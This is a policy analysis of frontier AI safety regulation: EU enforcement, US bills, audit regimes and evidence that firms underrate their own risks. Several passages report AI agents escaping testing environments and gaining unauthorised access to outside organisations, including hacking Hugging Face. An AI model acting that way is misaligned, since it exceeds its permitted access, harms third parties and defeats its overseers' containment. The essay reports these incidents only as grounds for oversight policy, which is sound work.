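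The exception for unavailable evaluators could be much wider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, reports that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards makes their work inconsistent. If a company asks three busy firms and all decline, it may well have made reasonable efforts. The shortage could then excuse developers from testing the models that most need it.

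The AI Office is filling in some of the missing detail. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also arranged a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with long-term, employee-like access to a company's staff, documents and unreleased models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long they should stay, what they may publish and who should grade them. An open duty lets the office raise its expectations without a new law, but developers do not yet know what it will expect.

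### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 had no means of enforcement in its first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

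The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than thirty providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Providers whose models carry systemic risk also got questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which draws on experience representing such companies.

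Two incidents that summer had already made the subject urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told these developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

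Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. The enforcement reported so far consists of questions, and nobody yet knows whether the Commission would fine a company for running a test badly.

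The inquiry has also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. But Article 55 expressly requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, the EU can require a company to attack its model before release but may have little power to make it do so safely.

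Capacity may limit the office more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also has a lead scientific adviser for testing and can draw on the independent scientists the Commission appointed in June. That is enough to examine a few models closely and perhaps to read the reports on the rest.

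To help official testers get an honest result, draft rules from March 2026 would let the Commission make a provider switch off its logs, so that the company could not track the evaluation. The Future of Life Institute (2026) urged the Commission to go further and list in the rules the kinds of access its testers may demand. Without such a list, a company could dispute each request while the model was already on sale.

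### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, as California and New York do, and adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework.

Auditing answers one of the main complaints about SB 53, that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises. If a developer has promised that outside biologists will adversarially test every new model, an auditor can ask for the contracts, dates and results, which would make it harder for the company to hide that it had skipped the work.

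But the audit does not require any red teaming. If a developer promises only "appropriate evaluations" in its framework, the auditor has little to check, so the audit, like SB 53's penalties, may reward vague promises. Developers also often release several models in a year, and an annual audit may not examine a model's tests until long after customers began using the model.

Illinois therefore belongs only partly to the middle position. It requires an outsider to examine the company but doesn't require anyone to attack the model. The EU does nearly the reverse. It requires the attack, and officials can object that the method was too weak even if the company did exactly what its framework promised. The two approaches would work well together, because an auditor could confirm that the tests took place as described and a small regulator could then focus on whether they were any good.

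### Complying with a weak test

Critics who want prescribed tests expect a duty that leaves the method open to produce a lot of documentation and little searching for flaws. A company under pressure to release a model could meet a duty to conduct and document adversarial testing by assigning junior staff, choosing attacks it had already trained the model to resist, stopping after a week and documenting everything neatly.

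The code makes such conduct harder to defend. The random samples would show some of the weakness, and the company would have to explain why it thought its method was up to date. An outside evaluator with good access would probably find what the junior staff missed. Much then depends on whether anyone compares the report with what better-run companies do. That comparison is feasible because there are so few frontier developers. If four of them give biologists hundreds of hours with the model and the fifth gives them two days, an official can ask the fifth for an explanation without first defining the state of the art.

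Timing is the more serious problem. As under SB 53, the report may arrive on the day of release, and no official has to approve the release. Unlike California, the AI Office can order the model withdrawn afterwards. That would work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but if the company has published the model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

### When "state of the art" becomes a list

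Developers worry that a method the law leaves open will become fixed in practice. Article 55 already refers to "standardised protocols". Once a harmonised standard exists, a company that follows it is presumed to comply, while one that invents a better method has to persuade the Commission. Most legal departments would choose the standard rather than risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

The code partly protects against this by requiring open-ended testing as well as planned tests. A company must also update its report when evaluation methods improve significantly, and at least every six months for the most capable models on the market, unless nothing material has changed. A formal standard could easily lose this flexibility, because the committees that write standards take years and tend to settle on what their members already do.

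Some fixed requirements would still be useful. They would make companies' results easier to compare, and they fit the gradual move towards rules that Schuett and colleagues expect. A standard could specify the harms to test for, the version of the model, the minimum access for outsiders and the form of the record, none of which changes very quickly, and leave the choice of attacks open. A standard that listed particular prompts or techniques would do more damage, since developers could train their models against them.

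Much will depend on whom the AI Office can hire. An experienced evaluator can recognise a good test that appears in no standard, but an official who is unsure will ask for one that a standard lists, and companies will learn to supply it.

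## The case for prescribed tests before a model may be released

Advocates of prescribed tests would move all four decisions from the developer to a public body. Their first concern is harm to outsiders. A company that releases a model with weak protection against biological misuse earns revenue from it, while an outbreak would mostly hurt people who never used the model and had no say in its release.

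In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and ARI (2026) asked US senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. In its letter, the coalition cited that summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

Danger to outsiders does not by itself justify requiring approval in advance. A newspaper can ruin a stranger's reputation, but in most democracies it needs no permission to print and pays damages afterwards if it was wrong. Advocates of approval therefore also have to show that paying damages afterwards would not work for AI.

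### Harm that cannot be undone

Damages and fines deter carelessness when the company can pay for the harm and the public can recover from it. A lender whose model wrongly rejects applicants can correct its decisions and compensate the people affected. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, nobody can reverse the deaths, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that liability does not undo a biological attack or a loss of control, and that publishing an evaluator's warning does not stop the developer from releasing the model.

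The argument is strong, but it covers only the few harms that are both enormous and permanent, so it gives no reason to hold back a model because it sometimes offers bad financial advice. It also depends on how good the test is. Suppose that 2 in every 100 new models could cause a catastrophe. If a prescribed test catches half of these, about 1 in 100 approved models will still be dangerous. If it catches only one in ten, about 1.8 in 100 will be, and every safe model will still have to wait for approval.

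Permanent harm can also begin before release. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, and a rule that applied only at release would probably not have stopped it. Because of such escapes, the coalition asked for independent evaluation before a company deploys a model internally, as well as before public release. Even this evaluation can't come before the model's first runs, because testing a model requires running it. Those runs need secure containment, whatever the law requires later.

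### The same test for every developer

A common test would also give officials results they can compare across developers, which developers' own reports under SB 53 do not. Suppose evaluators spend 300 hours attacking the biology safeguards of Aldermoor, the imaginary developer, and 300 hours attacking a rival's, with the same access to both. They find a universal jailbreak for one model after 10 hours and for the other after 250. Officials then learn which safeguards are weaker and roughly by how much.

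Prescribed tests also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Aldermoor found its hacking jailbreak in the fifth week of a six-week schedule. If a thorough repair takes another month and a rival releases in the meantime, Aldermoor may lose customers. A law that requires both companies to fix such faults before release removes most of that disadvantage. It may even favor the safer developer, whose model passes at the first attempt and reaches the market sooner.

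Senator Adam Schiff of California (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, but he wanted a law requiring every company to have them. Some of the biggest companies were asking for regulation.

However, a national law equalises conditions only among the companies it covers. An American rule would have little effect on a foreign developer that doesn't sell in the United States, so a company that fears such a competitor more than its domestic rivals would still feel pressure to hurry.

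### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would give the government some power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ in who does the testing and how much must happen before a release.

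| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer or model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Licensed verification organisations, hired by the largest developers |
| Who decides on the tests | The new regulator sets up the evaluations | The government sets the evaluations and the safety standards | Verifiers propose methods; a Commerce official approves them and sets minimum requirements |
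| What a release requires | Government approval | Testing, and compliance with the government's standards | A published report, but no approval |
| Who can stop a model | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Mostly give way; they survive in the later revision |

The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to the way governments approve medicines. It would create a full licensing system in which the most advanced models need approval before release, though private verifiers would do much of the examining. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

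They judge the SAFE AI Act to be stronger still. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. A model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

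In November, the sponsors published an outline and gave their reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said more mildly that companies should show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and that outsiders should check the work.

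The SAFE draft's weak point is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers would probably have released several generations of models. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but the delay is hard to reconcile with the argument that the danger is too urgent to wait and learn from experience.

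### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act belongs in this comparison mainly because of its blocking power. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, only seven weeks after publishing a much longer discussion draft.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves its heaviest duties for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Each must hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The review includes the risks from models the company uses only internally. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold need only an annual audit of whether they follow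 their own frameworks.

The bill doesn't name any tests. Each organisation that wants a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department decides whether they are good enough. The verifier gets access to the developer's systems, but the bill doesn't require anyone to attack a model, although the department's regulations could add that requirement. The term "red-teaming" appears once, in a list of subjects on which states could no longer impose new obligations.

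The bill also sets no ceiling on risk. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two verifiers could therefore apply the law correctly and still reach different conclusions, because one who expects the model to speed up medical research could accept a danger that a less hopeful one would reject.

Suppose a verifier finds that a very large developer's patch for a hacking jailbreak does not work. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on it. The model can stay on sale throughout. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

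A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can follow it with a 90-day final order and renew that order if the danger persists. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

MONITOR and FRONTIER differ in who has to prove their case when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. MONITOR keeps the model off the market until the government is satisfied, while FRONTIER lets people use it until the government can justify an order. Evidence about a new model is often thin, so this choice may well matter more than the choice of tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes another arrangement in the June draft, under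 which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release.

FRONTIER's main duties could also start late. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it had licensed a verifier with room for the work, the largest developers would have a year to hire one. That suggests a start about 18 months after enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If no suitable verifier came forward, the duty would never begin. This delay does not apply to the emergency powers.

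Trahan's revised version keeps the outside verifiers and the power to block dangerous models, and still sets no binding federal safety standards. Its main change is to leave stronger state laws in place. The July text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. That bar would have applied from enactment, a year before the federal duty to publish a safety framework began. The word "new" might have protected existing laws such as California's SB 53, but a developer would have had good reason to dispute this in court.

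Senate negotiators drafted a different compromise. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate that month wanted binding federal standards that states could still add to.

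### OpenAI's plan and the missed deadline

A law can make a test compulsory and still leave the developer free to release the model whatever the result. OpenAI proposed this in June 2026, in a blueprint for federal legislation that Khan reprints and criticises clause by clause. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

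Khan thinks the plan could work for most risks but is weakest for catastrophes, where it matters most that someone can stop the developer. The deadline makes this worse, because developers could release models untested when the evaluators are too busy to meet it. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, an evaluation takes the full 30, and CAISI has two teams. If five developers submit models on the same day, three can go on sale without an official evaluation. A developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to submit when the queue was long.

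OpenAI says the arrangement protects gradual releases and avoids relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that it is valuable to keep a lone government censor out of the process, but would prefer either funding that matches the work or a different default, such as a limited extension when CAISI runs out of time. An extension seems clearly better for a model that is more capable than anything on the market, because it gives the evaluators a few more weeks and still protects the company from indefinite delay.

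Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a competing one, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is under existing law. Legislators should probably give more weight to the bills a company circulates than to the principles it publishes.

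### A mistaken test with legal force

When developers choose their own tests, they make different mistakes, so one company may catch what another misses. A prescribed test can leave the same gap in every company's testing. If the official biology test omits one route to a dangerous pathogen, every model could pass and still help someone follow that route.

The think tank FAI supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it prefers licensing expert organisations to judge each developer's framework over writing detailed technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner article also argues for using private verifiers, on the grounds that the tests don't exist yet.

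That claim is too strong for some dangers. Government testers in Britain and the United States already attack safeguards against biological misuse and hacking, and they find serious faults. The claim is much closer to the truth for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Khan points out that neither has an agreed method of measurement. Whoever writes the first official benchmark will largely decide what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI's blueprint proposes that CAISI develop its methods with the developers.

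Supporters of prescribed tests reply that Congress need not write the tests itself. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is built to adapt as the technology changes. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator would review its framework rules every year and revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

Delegating test design to an agency helps, but updating the tests still takes time. A federal agency that changes a binding rule normally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and give reasons. Khan regards this procedure as a protection, because outsiders can object when a developer lobbies for a softer test, and companies can plan for changes. However, it also means that official tests will usually lag behind the best private ones. Lawmakers could reduce the effect of this lag by prescribing a small common set of tests and giving evaluators extra hours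 to try attacks of their own choosing. The results of those attacks would be harder to compare, but they might reveal problems that the common tests had missed.

### Large companies and new competitors

Compulsory approval could also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can spread the cost of evaluations, lawyers and delay over billions of dollars of revenue, while a new competitor has to pay before it has sold anything. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to join the frontier.

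The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. FRONTIER's verification duty exempts most firms, since few have $5 billion of revenue. But a company that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned only $1 billion would also be exempt, however dangerous its model was. An exemption based on revenue therefore protects competition partly by setting aside the argument from irreversible harm, which depends on what the model can do.

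Government testing would avoid some of this conflict. Khan notes that there are about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess them directly instead of creating a market of private assessors. If the government also paid, new companies would face no evaluation fee, and assessors would not depend on developers for income. The SAFE draft's embedded evaluators fit this approach, although the company would still bear the cost of waiting.

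NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets and private records. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, safety advocates answer that doing without outside verifiers would be riskier. The July text lets the largest developers impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules on a verifier, but the verifier must describe in its report any serious limit on its access.

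### The incentives of officials

Officials who can block a model have interests of their own. They have a reason to delay, because they can expect an inquiry if they approve a model that later contributes to a disaster, while the people who would have benefited from a useful model may never know what they missed if it is held back for three months. Pressure from ministers, investors or the armed forces to approve a model can be just as strong. A government might also use the power to block models to punish a company it dislikes for unrelated reasons.

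The need for expertise creates another conflict of interest. Khan expects a credible evaluator to hire from frontier companies, because few other people have the necessary skills, and some of those hires will want to go back. Khan therefore recommends rules that bar staff from cases involving former employers and make them wait before returning to industry. These rules would not close the pay gap. A bill can also give an agency far more duties than it can carry out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this complaint about the official whom the July text puts in charge.

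The sponsors' answer is due process. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary must give written reasons for a final order and notify Congress within three days, and the developer can challenge the order in a federal court in Washington. These rules protect companies reasonably well against an arbitrary ban, but they protect the public much less against officials who are too lenient, because the bill has no matching procedure for someone who thinks the Secretary should have acted and did not.

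### Approval as a guarantee

Customers may read official approval as proof that a model is safe, when it means only that particular testers did not find certain faults in the time they had. In the earlier example, where the test caught half the dangerous models, about 1 approved model in 100 could still cause a catastrophe. A hospital or bank that relied on the approval might skip its own checks. The developer might stop looking for faults after a pass, or argue in court that it had done all the law required.

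Supporters can answer that approval need not protect the developer from lawsuits. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so passing the tests would not end their responsibility. OpenAI's blueprint also opposes blanket exemptions from liability. Khan notes that the blueprint leaves open whether a compliant company would still be liable for harm its model causes, or could at least present its compliance as evidence of care.

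The July FRONTIER text protects verifiers more than developers. A licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries resulting from its own wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would risk only its licence and reputation, not damages, and its fees would come from the developer it had failed to examine properly.

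## Do organisations underrate their own risks?

Risk-based discretion relies on developers' own judgment of danger. Nobody can directly check that judgment for the worst dangers, because the catastrophes developers try to foresee have not happened. There are economic reasons to expect companies to search too little for dangers that mostly threaten other people, and to rate a risk too low when a high rating costs them money. Researchers and auditors have checked how well banks, Boeing and employers in New York City assessed themselves under some form of regulation.

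### When testing pays for the developer

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run one more test before releasing a model. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, *d* the chance that the test finds the flaw if it is there, and *H* the harm the flaw would do after release. The developer would bear only a share *s* of that harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The test costs *c* whether or not it finds anything, and fixing the flaw costs *f*.

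The test changes the outcome only if the flaw exists and the testers find it, which has probability *p·d*. In that case the developer avoids its own share of the harm and pays for the repair. It therefore gains from testing if

*p·d·(s·H − f) > c*

Society as a whole gains if

*p·d·(H − f) > c*

The two conditions differ only in *s*. If the developer would bear less than the full harm, it will lose money on some tests that are worth running for society.

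Aldermoor, the imaginary developer with five testers, has a new model with a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw that would do $10 billion of damage. The company owns about $500 million, so no court could make it pay for more than 5% of the damage. A test that costs $20 million has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and a repair would cost $50 million. Before the cost of the test, Aldermoor's expected gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × ($500 million − $50 million), or $4.5 million. Society's is 0.02 × 0.5 × ($10 billion − $50 million), or $99.5 million. Aldermoor therefore skips the test, even though the expected benefit to society is almost five times what the test costs. It would run the test only if it had to pay for more than 20.5% of the damage, or $2.05 billion, which is about four times what it owns.

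In this example, Aldermoor knows the true chance of a flaw and is still better off financially if it doesn't test for one. More honest or better-informed managers would therefore make the same choice, unless they cared about more than the company's money. Because Aldermoor skips the test, its risk assessment will contain no evidence of a flaw, and a reader may take that as a good sign.

If Aldermoor bore less than 0.5% of the harm, repairing the flaw would cost the company more than it stood to lose, so it would leave the flaw in place even after finding it. A law that required the test but set no requirements for the result would then achieve very little.

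The model is crude and probably understates how willing developers are to test. It treats the company as indifferent to risk, when managers may fear bankruptcy or feel responsible for the people they could hurt. It also ignores the ordinary bugs that a test finds, which a developer wants to fix for its customers' sake. On the other hand, the model assumes that the company knows *p*. An optimistic developer that put the chance of a flaw at 0.5% would value the test at only about $1.1 million.

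### What a race changes

Besides paying for testers and equipment, a developer that delays a release for testing loses customers if a rival is about to release a similar model. Society loses much less from the delay, because those customers can still get a model from the rival.

In the table, Aldermoor has enough money to pay for 25% of the harm, and then it faces a rival. Waiting while the rival releases costs Aldermoor $30 million in sales. If a law makes the rival run the same test, Aldermoor loses only $3 million, because its revenue arrives a few weeks late.

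| Situation | Aldermoor's gain from testing | Aldermoor's cost | Society's gain | Does Aldermoor test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears 5% of the harm, no rival | $4.5 million | $20 million | $99.5 million | No |
| Bears 25%, no rival | $24.5 million | $20 million | $99.5 million | Yes |
| Bears 25%, rival about to release | $24.5 million | $50 million | $99.5 million | No |
| Bears 25%, rival must test too | $24.5 million | $23 million | $99.5 million | Yes |
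| Bears 5%, no rival, test finds only 10% of flaws | $0.9 million | $20 million | $19.9 million | No |

Aldermoor, which bears 25% of the harm, does slightly better under a common rule than without one, so it might well lobby for the rule. This may partly explain why some of the biggest AI companies have asked for regulation. A developer that bears only 5% of the harm loses money on the test even when no competitor is racing it, so it would oppose the rule and comply only if the law forced it to.

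In the last row, the test finds only one flaw in ten and costs slightly more than it is worth, even to society. The incentives argument therefore justifies requiring a test only if the test is reasonably good.

### The reward for a low rating

A company may also have a reason to play down a danger it has already found, because many rules attach heavier duties to a higher risk rating and let the company do the rating. California's SB 53, for example, lets each developer decide whether its model has become dangerous enough to need the protections the developer promised.

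A company that thinks only of money will understate its risk if the saving exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose Aldermoor would have to spend $40 million on safeguards if it crossed its own threshold, and the chance that anyone would prove a false rating wrong is 10%. A maximum fine of $1 million, as in California, then amounts to an expected cost of $100,000. The fine would have to exceed $400 million to make an honest rating the less expensive choice. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) takes the same principle from earlier work by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, that the expected punishment must be larger than the cost of reporting honestly.

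An organisation can underrate its own risks without anyone lying. A team that knows a high risk score will delay the product may stop looking for problems a little sooner, or pick the milder of two defensible methods. Closer inspection may even make underrating worse in one respect, because a company that must hand over every test result has a reason to run fewer tests.

### Banks that set their own capital requirements

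The best evidence comes from banking, because it soon becomes clear whether a bank's predictions about which borrowers will default were right. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers fail to repay. Under the older rules, every loan in a broad category needed the same amount of capital. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany implemented in 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

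In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans to study what followed. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use their own models. These were the largest banks and accounted for about half the loans. They switched one group of loans at a time because a supervisor had to approve each model first.

The gradual switch made a very good comparison possible. Two banks might lend to the same firm in the same year and both have to estimate its chance of defaulting within twelve months, but only one bank's estimate would determine how much capital its loan needed, because the other bank's loan was still waiting for approval to switch. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital. At a typical level of risk, that reduced the required capital by about 12.5%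 to 17.5%.

The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. If regulators had used those rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The same banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules did not have this bias.

Several other results suggest that the incentive caused the gap. The gap was widest where a bank had most to gain, for instance when it was short of capital, and where the rules gave it most discretion. It was smaller for the few firms rated by an outside credit agency, possibly because a supervisor could have compared the agency's rating with the bank's own figure. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, so they probably had some idea of the real risk. This last piece of evidence is weaker than the rest because the register does not record interest rates, and Behn and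 colleagues had to reconstruct them for a much smaller sample.

They do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans didn't suddenly drop when those loans moved to the new system, and the bias appeared mainly in new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The models seem to have become less accurate once money depended on their output. This happened even though supervisors had approved each model, banks had used it internally for at least three years, and the rules required them to check it annually. The worry for AI is that an official could approve a developer's testing method and still receive biased results from it.

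Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in the United States by comparing what 15 large banks reported between 2010 and 2013 about loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Estimates of the chance of default differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by 33%. That value determines how much capital the bank needs for the loan.

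Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates tended to fall relative to other banks' when its own capital ran low. The gap between these banks' estimates and others' was also wider for privately owned borrowers, about which outsiders know less. The idea that banks with little capital are simply run by optimists would not easily explain either result.

Later data are less bleak. *Severity over quantity*, a European Central Bank working paper by Beyer and Kund, examines 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that led supervisors to impose tougher requirements until the bank fixed its model. These requirements added at least €10 billion in total to the capital that banks had to hold. The most serious faults mainly involved poor data handling, which looks more like carelessness than strategy. Beyer and Kund also report that many banks deliberately add a safety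 margin to their estimates, and cite other supervisory data in which a sizeable share of models did not underestimate risk. They counted only inspections that led to tougher requirements, so their figures do not show what proportion of models were too optimistic.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that an aircraft meets the rules. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

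Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing let it act on the reading of a single sensor. On both flights that sensor was faulty, and the software forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. The company assumed that pilots could deal with a malfunction, although most did not know the software existed.

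An internal email from 2013 shows how the benefits of a low risk rating influenced Boeing. The company planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function to avoid heavier certification requirements and extra pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing was under strong pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and the House staff found that this led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule.

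Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to an unexpected activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and the law did not require it to. In 2016 another employee with delegated authority raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but nobody passed those concerns to the FAA.

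A report by one party's staff deserves some caution, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached overlapping conclusions. Its 2021 audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough. The Columbian, a Washington state newspaper, reported that FAA officials began asking detailed questions about the software in January 2019, nearly 20 months after airlines started flying the plane.

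This is one case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often delegated certification fails. It does show that a company with a lot to lose can still misjudge a danger. Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid a crash, and regulators grounded its best-selling aircraft for at least 18 months. In the terms of the testing model, Boeing bore a large share of the harm. It failed mostly because it underestimated the danger, relying on a wrong assumption about pilots that would have been expensive to question.

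The case also somewhat weakens the argument for official testing, because it shows that a regulator can adopt a company's view of the company's own risk even when the regulator runs the test. The House staff documented several instances in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the plane fly again.

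### Employers who decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 even lets employers judge whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for racial and gender bias, and must publish the results. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law could therefore apply to one employer and not to another that uses identical software.

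*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to find out how many employers complied. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

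Some of the 95% probably used no such tool, and others may have had good grounds for thinking that theirs fell outside the definition, so we cannot conclude that all of these employers broke the law. The sample was also mostly companies that hire graduates of one university. When an organisation decides for itself whether a duty applies, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the organisation is exempt, ignorant of the law or hiding something, a problem the researchers named "null compliance". Still, the number of public audits stayed low. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits.

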